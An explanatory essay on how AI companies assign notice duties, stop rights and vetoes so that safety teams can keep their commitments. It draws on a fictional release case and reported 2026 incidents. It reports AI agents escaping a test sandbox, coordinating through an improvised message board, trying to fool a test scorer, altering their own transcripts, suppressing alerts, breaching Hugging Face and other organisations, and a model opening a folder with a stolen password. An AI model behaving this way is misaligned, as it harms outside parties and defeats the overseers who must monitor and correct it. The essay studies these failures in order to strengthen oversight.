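# Internal decision rights that let AI safety teams keep their commitments

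## What does a safety team need in order to keep a commitment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models promise to test them for dangerous abilities, hold them back if the safeguards are too weak, and report serious incidents. A commitment is a stated promise about what the company will or will not do, whether made to the public, a government, a partner, its own staff or even an AI model. The safety team, meaning the staff who assess a model's risks, is usually responsible for keeping commitments. But the operational teams that train the model, run it, connect it to products and sell it can act without the safety team, so they can break a promise that they did not make and may not have read. Internal decision rights are a company's rules about who must be told of a planned action, who may halt it, and who decides when colleagues disagree.

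AI companies make many of their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The frameworks are weaker on who is responsible for each risk. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies, ten earned at least half marks for their go/no-go procedures, but the median score for naming a risk's owner was zero.

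### One release, from training to launch

Suppose a company starts training a new model in January and plans to launch it on 1 June. It has made four commitments. Its safety team will test the model's skill at cyberattacks before anyone uses it, including the company's own engineers. The company will launch only if those tests show that the safeguards work. It will give a government institute the finished model two weeks before launch, and it will tell the institute about any serious incident within three days. Company rules also require the head of the safety team to sign off on every launch, unless the chief executive decides otherwise.

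In February the training team adds practice tasks in which the model breaks into simulated networks, because such tasks make it better at programming. This breaks no promise, but the safety team is now preparing tests for a weaker model than the one it will get. In March some engineers want to try the half-trained model, and a colleague connects it to the company's coding tool. He thinks of this as a trial, but it breaks the commitment to test before use. It is also internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and her co-authors expect the most advanced systems to be used first by their own developers, so a commitment that covers only public release would begin after those systems were already in use.

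In April the model uses a password from an old file to open a folder that nobody had given it access to. The engineer on duty records this as a software bug, and the three days pass. By then the training run is behind schedule, and management lends it two thirds of the computing power that the safety team had reserved.

Sales staff, meanwhile, sign a contract that gives a large customer access on 1 June. The training team finishes the model on 27 May, too late to give the institute its two weeks. The safety team has five days for tests that would take four with its full share of computers but will take twelve because it has only a third of that share. On 31 May the product team loosens a filter that was refusing too many harmless requests, so the safety team is no longer testing the safeguard that customers will get. The head of the safety team refuses to sign. The head of product goes to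 the chief executive, who listens to both of them and launches on time.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It argues that companies should record the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

### The rights involved

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. In the example, nobody had that authority over the use of unfinished models, so whoever had access to the settings decided.

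A notice requirement is a duty to tell a named person or team about a planned action or an incident by a set time. A requirement that covered internal deployment would have involved the safety team in the March decision. One that covered every unauthorised access, regardless of how serious the engineer on duty thought it was, would have applied to the password incident.

A stop right is authority to halt work for a limited time until someone more senior decides. Because the halt expires, a company can give this right to people it would never allow to make the final decision. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a stop right for a project run by the US government rather than by a company. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. That person might then have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and a longer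 pause would need more senior approval. She reasons that the people working directly with a model will usually notice trouble first. She accepts that someone could use a safety concern as a pretext for sabotaging the project, and she relies on the senior approval requirement to limit the harm.

A veto goes further, because it is the authority to forbid an action and no one else in the company can reverse that decision. The signature in the example was not a veto, since the chief executive could launch without it. An escalation path is the fixed order of people or bodies to whom staff can take a disagreement. The path in the example had only one step, so the head of the safety team could not appeal to the board after the chief executive had decided.

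In March, the engineer connected the model without giving the safety team the notice or the say in the decision that it was due. On 1 June, the chief executive heard the team's case and overruled it. A stronger right to refuse would not have helped in March because the team was not notified, and earlier notice alone would not have stopped the chief executive from overruling the team in June.

An older argument supports giving some of these rights to people outside the operational teams. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result. It argues that where decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive partly by separating the people who approve and monitor decisions from those who propose and carry them out. The engineer in March did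 the first three steps himself. The paper is about protecting shareholders and other investors, not the public, but its condition seems to apply here too, since the people who launch a model would bear only a small part of any large harm it did.

### Formal and real authority

A team can have the right to make a decision without controlling the outcome. In a standard economic account of this gap, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". The two can diverge when whoever holds the right to decide lacks information that others have.

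In their model a subordinate looks for a project and proposes it to a boss, who has the last word. At first neither knows which of the candidate projects are good. The subordinate finds out with probability e and the boss with probability E, and each can improve the odds by spending more effort. A boss who has found out picks her own favourite. A boss who has not does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is worth something to her on average, while a blind choice of her own might turn out very badly. Say her favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of that. She can then expect

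EB + (1 − E)eαB

less the cost of her own effort. The second term covers the cases in which she rubber-stamps. She has formal authority in those cases too, but the subordinate has the real authority.

A safety team with the right to approve launches is in the boss's position, and an operational team is in the subordinate's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the operational team always has a launch ready, that a fully informed safety team would approve four launches in five, and that the safety team signs any launch it hasn't investigated. If it investigates nine launches in ten, about 2 per cent of all launches are ones it signed but should have refused. If it investigates one in ten, the figure is 18 per cent, even though the rule about signatures is the same.

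Even this model overstates the power of a safety team that others bypass. It assumes that the boss always knows a project exists, even if she knows nothing about its merits, because it cannot start without her. The March deployment did start without the safety team, and a team cannot veto a launch it never hears about. It can object once it finds out, but by then it holds a weaker right. According to Aghion and Tirole, a boss who can only halt work already under way, at some cost, will do so only when the damage exceeds that cost. Disconnecting a coding tool in March might have taken an afternoon, but withdrawing a product from customers with contracts is far more expensive. And where nobody can undo the harm, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that only someone who can act beforehand has any control.

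Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the rubber-stamping result depends on the boss preferring a mediocre project to none. If one of the candidate projects would do her real harm, and the subordinate can show her evidence that she can verify, an uninformed boss can regain some power by refusing every project until the evidence rules out the harmful one. A safety team with a right to refuse can use the same strategy, because a dangerous model is worse than no launch.

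In practice the evidence would come as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a report that argues, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the parts as a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. Under such a rule, those who want to launch have to make the case, so the safety team no longer has to discover the danger by itself. How much this helps depends on how well anyone can check the evidence. Checking is instant and free in the model, but for AI it is neither. Hastings-Woodhouse, who wants safety cases at every major stage of development, thinks that nobody can yet write full ones for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and she warns that a model may deliberately underperform in tests.

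The model also suggests that a veto can discourage teams from sharing the information needed to use it. A subordinate's gain from having a better-informed boss is proportional to β − e, where β is the share of his own benefit that he keeps when she makes the choice and e, as before, is the chance that he has found the project he wants. A product team that knows what it wants to launch has an e close to one, so it does better by keeping quiet unless its interests nearly coincide with the safety team's. A purely advisory safety team might hear more, since talking to it carries less risk. (In the basic model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule never loses by informing the boss, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in richer versions.) If this reasoning is right, a company that grants a veto but relies on goodwill for information gives operational teams a reason to say less.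 It then needs a separate rule requiring those teams to give notice, with consequences for ignoring it.

### Four ways a commitment fails

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to stop an AI system protects nobody unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it. Any one of these four can be missing on its own, and how the commitment fails depends on which one is missing.

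A commitment can fail because nobody tells the safety team, as happened in March and again with the password in April. This need not involve bad faith. The engineer on duty judged the seriousness himself, though he was in no position to, and he may never have heard of the three-day promise. This failure is hard to manage because it leaves no trace where the safety team would look. A team that counts its objections and how many it won could show an excellent record for a year in which colleagues bypassed it every week.

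Someone may also tell the team too late. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss can start checking only when the proposal arrives, and the product has a limited life on the market, so every day of checking is a day of lost profit. The shorter the product's life, the less carefully she checks, and below a certain length she approves without looking. They also mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they waited for the finished document before getting involved. The safety team was in much the same position on 27 May. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate might deliberately hold back a project his boss would reject, to reduce the chance that she overrules him, though a boss who expects this may look hardest at whatever arrives last. They don't model this formally.

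A safety team with full information and enough time can still be overruled. That is not always a mistake, since safety staff can misjudge a risk and a chief executive may see drawbacks that they do not. Whether it breaks a commitment depends on the wording. The events of 1 June broke a promise not to launch without successful tests, but they would not have broken a promise to consider the safety team's advice. Only a veto would have been certain to prevent the launch, and economists disagree about whether a company can grant one. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that it cannot, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, formal authority exists only at the top, and anything the boss delegates rests on an informal understanding that both sides find worth keeping. Aghion and Tirole accept that a contract, a corporate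 charter, custom or the law can give someone lower down an irrevocable right to decide. The two positions are closer than they look. A veto that rests on the chief executive's word lasts only as long as she wants it to, as Baker and colleagues describe, and it can outlast her change of mind only if it rests on something she has no power to alter.

Finally, the company can leave every right in place and take away what the team needs to use it: its staff, its computing power, or the promise itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, anything that makes investigation harder for the boss lowers E, and real authority passes to the subordinate without any change in the rules. The loan of computers in April had this effect. The head of the safety team had no say in the loan because her signature covered launches, and the loan was a scheduling decision. This can happen without any hostility to safety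 work. Aghion and Tirole find that a profit-seeking firm does best to give a boss more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, since people show more initiative when they expect less interference, and a company could leave its safety team short of resources for equally ordinary reasons.

Losing the promise itself is the hardest of these losses to notice. All twelve frameworks covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, which is sensible while the science is changing. But suppose the fictional company had rewritten its framework on 30 May to require tests only "where practicable". The launch two days later would have broken no promise about testing, and the head of the safety team would have had no broken commitment to cite when she refused to sign.

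## What happens when the safety team is not told?

In the fictional company, the engineer on duty recorded a model's use of an old password as a software bug, so nobody responsible for the promise to report incidents heard about it in time. Something similar happened on a far larger scale at OpenAI in 2026. From May to July, several groups of staff saw signs that AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) were getting out of the research environment meant to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

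The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to see what a model can do without them. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and a prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. A safety team that could only sign off launches would have had no opportunity to use that power, and would have depended on somebody telling it what was happening in the tests.

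Outside investigators later found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not provided, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI research organisations. The investigators think the attack grew out of agents' attempts to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

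### Warnings in May, June and July

In its own technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI says its staff first noticed signs of the agents' behaviour around 26 May. An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in an internal store of software packages, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The board had started two weeks earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a file it needed for its task. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told.

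A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Investigators traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

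According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. But the staff who investigated the June alarm had known about the board for a week when the store crashed, and another team had seen it about six weeks before the tests resumed. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. If it was those leaders, or anyone relying on them, they approved it without knowing about the board.

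### What notice could have changed

The restart is the best evidence that a notice requirement might have prevented harm. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with a software flaw. Someone who knew about the message board would have had reason to ask whether agents that had learned to exchange messages would find another way to do it. OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced this habit and had probably made the agents more likely to think of using the store as a message board. If told about the board, the leaders might still have restarted the tests, perhaps with closer monitoring, but they would have considered the agents' habit of exchanging messages and not just the software flaw.

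The case is weaker for 27 June. Staff had the information then and a chance to recommend stopping, but they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking skill sets off alarms about hacking, so an alarm traced to ExploitGym could look like a normal result of the test. If staff had been required to tell the safety team, people with a different background would have seen the same facts. OpenAI now writes that recognising this kind of behaviour can take specialists from several teams, including security, safety and alignment (the work of making models act as their developers intend). We can only guess whether those specialists would have stopped the run in June. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

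It is also unclear whether anybody broke a rule. OpenAI cites no rule that required the team in May or the on-call staff in June to tell anyone in particular. The company already had an incident response plan for AI safety, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from different parts of the company, and a board committee on safety and security. Neither the group nor the committee appears in OpenAI's account of the three warnings, although OpenAI says both were part of the review that followed.

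OpenAI is now adding a protocol to the plan that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams they must involve, and who decides on pausing work, informing affected parties and resuming work. OpenAI probably lacked clear rules on these points in June, since it set out to write them in August. If so, staff could have followed every existing rule without telling the safety team. California's attorney general, however, alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If he is right, the company may have needed better enforcement more than new rules.

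A duty to report everything odd would overwhelm a safety team. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and it says cheating is hard to distinguish from welcome ingenuity. Wijk and colleagues report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. A safety team that received a notice for every suspicious act would read few of them properly. It would then keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but lose real authority.

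OpenAI plans to sort incidents by severity. That should limit the number of reports, but it still depends on staff judging severity, as the on-call staff did on 27 June. Their judgement would matter less if certain events always counted as serious. OpenAI says the new framework will cover behaviour such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Agents had done both by 26 May. A rule that made either one reportable regardless of apparent harm would have required staff to report what they observed in May.

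Almost everything known about who saw these warnings comes from OpenAI. The company set the scope of the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment beyond free use of its models, and thought the company forthcoming. They also acknowledge that their wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but these concern the agents' behaviour, and no outsider has published a comparable account of what the staff did.

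### When nobody has anything to report

After 8 July, the problem became that apparently no one at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing. They used the internet for days and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half of them. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

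On 19 July an alarm went off about OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents were also attacking. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

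A rule requiring staff to tell the safety team would have achieved nothing between 8 and 19 July if no staff knew of the problem. OpenAI lacked adequate detection. It had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used this mostly on agents doing internal coding work and much less on research. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. If those researchers argued for such monitoring before July, the gap in detection began when they lost that argument.

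OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and the investigators' remit did not include checking the claims in its report. The company also had trouble establishing what it was running. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

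Monitoring can also become less reliable as models improve. Agents in the July tests researched ways to alter their own transcripts, on the false assumption that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but they give different impressions of how far staff can trust what they read. California's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A requirement to notify the safety team fails in such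 cases if it depends on an alert.

Even when an alarm works, it can take hours for anyone to stop the activity. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Tracing the alarm to ExploitGym took up part of the delay. OpenAI has since been building tools that can find and halt a whole class of tests at once. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

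The response on 20 September seems to have been slower than that. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is accurate, detection had improved from days to minutes since July. Stricter rules on notice would help if nobody read the alert during those two hours, but if somebody read it and let the run continue, OpenAI would need a clearer duty to stop the run.

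### Telling people outside the company

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public the day after. It told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software one day after responders found the damage. Security staff have an established practice of reporting flaws to whoever makes the software, and they followed it here even though they had not explained the message board to their own leaders. OpenAI had no equally established practice for reporting what its agents did. It had glimpsed their unauthorised internet access in May, but the public did not learn of it until August.

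In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The timing suggests that both companies searched their old records after seeing what happened at OpenAI. If so, their alarms had missed these events too, or staff had seen them and not passed them on.

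The longest delay at OpenAI may concern Australia. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises California's claim that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A separate lawsuit by four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes the target as a government healthcare database. The press reports it cites date from 23 September.

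| What happened | When the company noticed | When outsiders heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reached the internet from the research environment, 26 May | Around 26 May, by one internal team | The public, in August | Little or none, then ten weeks or more |
| OpenAI agents took administrator control of the package store, 26 June | In part on 27 June, fully on 5 July | JFrog, 6 July | Nine days, then one day |
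| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; the public, 21 July | Nine days from the start of the attack, then none |
| OpenAI models accessed data on Australian government websites, June (alleged) | – | Press reports, 23 September | Twelve weeks or more in all |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations in tests going back to April | – | The public, 30 July | About three months or more for the earliest tests |

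Whether a company keeps a promise to report incidents on time depends on when the deadline starts to run. Suppose OpenAI had promised, like the fictional company, to report any serious incident within three days. It would easily have kept that promise to Hugging Face if the three days ran from when it knew of the attack, but if they ran from the attack itself, the deadline would have passed before it began to investigate. Counting from discovery makes sense because a company can hardly promise to report what it has not noticed, but it rewards a company for not looking unless the company also promises to monitor. Someone also has to decide when "the company" knows. If one team's observation counts, then OpenAI knew about unauthorised internet access in late May, and the three days ran out before June.

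Late disclosure seems to have been common across the industry. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The framework addresses the kind of judgement that went wrong on 27 June, but it governs public disclosure and does not ensure that one team's observation reaches another.

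### The California lawsuit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign, unlike missing one, requires somebody to have seen it, and OpenAI's own timeline contains examples of both. The difference may not matter much to a claim that the company misled people about its oversight, but it matters a great deal to anyone designing internal rules.

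The complaint also claims that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. This simplifies OpenAI's account, in which the company's own alarm on 19 July started the investigation and led it to contact Hugging Face, whose response connected the two incidents.

The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had disclosed 27 of these incidents by the time of the lawsuit, and notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The other fifty or so might be trivial, still under investigation, or serious. Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of refusing to supply the details that would show which.

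OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, given what Anthropic and Meta have disclosed. The reply is weaker on whether OpenAI had been warned, because the May and June warnings came from inside the company, and the behavior of other companies' models has no bearing on who at OpenAI passed those warnings on.

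NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If the state can prove this, it would matter more than the number of incidents to the question of whether the safety team is told. In May a group of employees saw something that should not have been happening and had to decide whether to tell anyone. A written duty to report makes that decision easier, but it helps much less when employees expect to suffer for reporting.

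## What happens when the safety team is told but loses?

In June 2025, OpenAI staff disagreed over whether to warn the police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The company banned her account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

Unlike the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, this warning reached people whose job was to assess it. They worked on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which is not a safety team in the usual sense because it deals with dangerous users rather than dangerous models. But if the lawsuits over the shooting are right, someone more senior overruled them, as happened to the fictional head of safety on 1 June.

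### Who decided not to call the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. Software detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

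The letter mentions no disagreement. The Wall Street Journal had reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do, but other outlets summarise its report differently. In *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that the group itself decided against alerting the authorities. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, writes that some of the employees urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders overruled them.

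People who were at the school filed thirty complaints against OpenAI on 2 September. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes these claims about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

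Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the remarks NPR quotes, he does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

British Columbia has sued too, and its version is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026), the province alleges that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended a referral, but leaders declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold" for threats that were both credible and imminent. If that is what happened, reviewers and leaders may have agreed about the user and disagreed only about the standard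 for referral. The attack came eight months later, so it was arguably not imminent in June 2025. The leaders may therefore have applied their rule correctly, in which case the main fault would lie in the rule. A right to appeal would have achieved little if whoever heard the appeal had to apply the same threshold.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary writes that the criteria now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing, and that OpenAI would refer the account to the police today. She says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI already had a rule that would have sent this case to the police, but nobody reopened the file. The Canadian AI minister's office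 says that OpenAI has now reviewed past cases, but that it would be "premature" to call its measures sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

The investigators wanted the company to call the police, so a stop right would not have helped them. Halting a disputed launch keeps the public safe while colleagues argue, but when the dispute is about calling the police, the police know nothing until the argument ends. The investigators would have needed the authority to make the referral themselves.

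There are good reasons not to give every reviewer that authority. People tell ChatGPT private things, many who write about violence will never commit any, and a mistaken report could bring armed police to someone's door. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, in which staff pushed for more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year and the legal team argued for users' privacy. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) calls for greater openness from the companies rather than more referrals. Since Kwon oversees both the investigators and the lawyers, a dispute between them would presumably go to him.

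The staff who wanted more referrals now seem to have won. OpenAI says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 25 times the highest earlier figure. But OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the two figures may not be comparable. The increase also doesn't show how many of the referrals were justified.

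Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained reviewers assess flagged conversations and pass the most serious on for deeper investigation against structured criteria. The company notifies the police of any "imminent and credible risk". Users can appeal against a ban, but the post describes no way for a reviewer who wants to call the police to appeal if a manager disagrees, and it does not say who makes the final decision.

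Outsiders still cannot check how OpenAI handled the case. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and practices and for details of the attacker's interactions with its products. The commissioner ordered it to hand them over in September, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

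### Less time to test

A safety team can also lose without anyone deciding against it, if the launch date leaves too little time to check for problems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites that report as one of several signs that AI companies were cutting corners.

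Another of its examples dates from that April, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its standard model. The new version agreed enthusiastically with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after reports that this could be dangerous for people with mental illness. Days earlier, an employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly. Obsolete does not report that safety staff asked for more time or that a longer test would have caught the problem, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI was releasing updates quickly than that its safety team lost an argument.

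A fall in testing time from months to days could be harmless if most of the testing has become automatic. Suppose testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. They would find it about 95 per cent of the time in sixty days, but only 23 per cent of the time in five. If new software let them work ten times as fast, they would find it about 92 per cent of the time in five days. But some tests are hard to speed up. A company testing whether a model helps a beginner with laboratory work has to wait for the beginner to do the work.

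The harm a short deadline does depends on the rule for unfinished tests. If a launch goes ahead unless the safety team has found a problem, every lost day of testing makes the launch more likely, and the people who want to launch have little reason to hand over the model early. If the launch has to wait for complete results, handing over the model late makes them miss their launch date. The fictional company had promised to follow the second rule, but its chief executive in effect followed the first by launching with the tests unfinished.

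Outsiders may learn how thorough the tests were only after a launch. In 2025, customers were already using the flagship model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when the laboratory published a safety report for it. Obsolete notes that the report took weeks to appear and that the first version was light on detail.

### Resources and reorganisations

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team did not get the computing power the company had promised it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left for Anthropic in 2024. He accused OpenAI in a post of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

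This commitment was unusual because it was meant to benefit the safety team. A right to refuse launches would not have secured the computers. If management gave them to other teams, the research went more slowly, but no launch or incident would have drawn attention to the shortfall. Leike could complain or leave, and his complaint attracted wide attention only after he left.

OpenAI later dissolved the team. It also dissolved a second team, AGI Readiness, which had worked on how to prepare the company and society for AI as capable as people. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that that team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024.

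The most recent changes came in July 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research division and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. That team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them.

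OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Much of the dispute may be about the word "disbanded", since nobody contests that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, has moved to work on AI that improves itself.

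There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. TNW points out that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that its members may sit far from the engineers who know the models best. A safety specialist working alongside the team that saw the agents' message board in May might have heard about it the same day. In the fictional company, a specialist in the training team would have known in February that the model was practising break-ins, and could have argued against it or planned harder tests.

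In Aghion and Tirole's terms, integration raises the chance that the safety side is informed. But their model treats the boss's interests as fixed, and an assessor's interests may change with her position. If the person who runs the launch also decides her pay and promotion, she has a reason to approve it. Even without pressure, she may come to share her colleagues' view of which risks are acceptable. Fama and Jensen's argument for separate approval applies here. Integration therefore seems to help most by giving assessors early notice, and to do the most harm by making them less willing to refuse.

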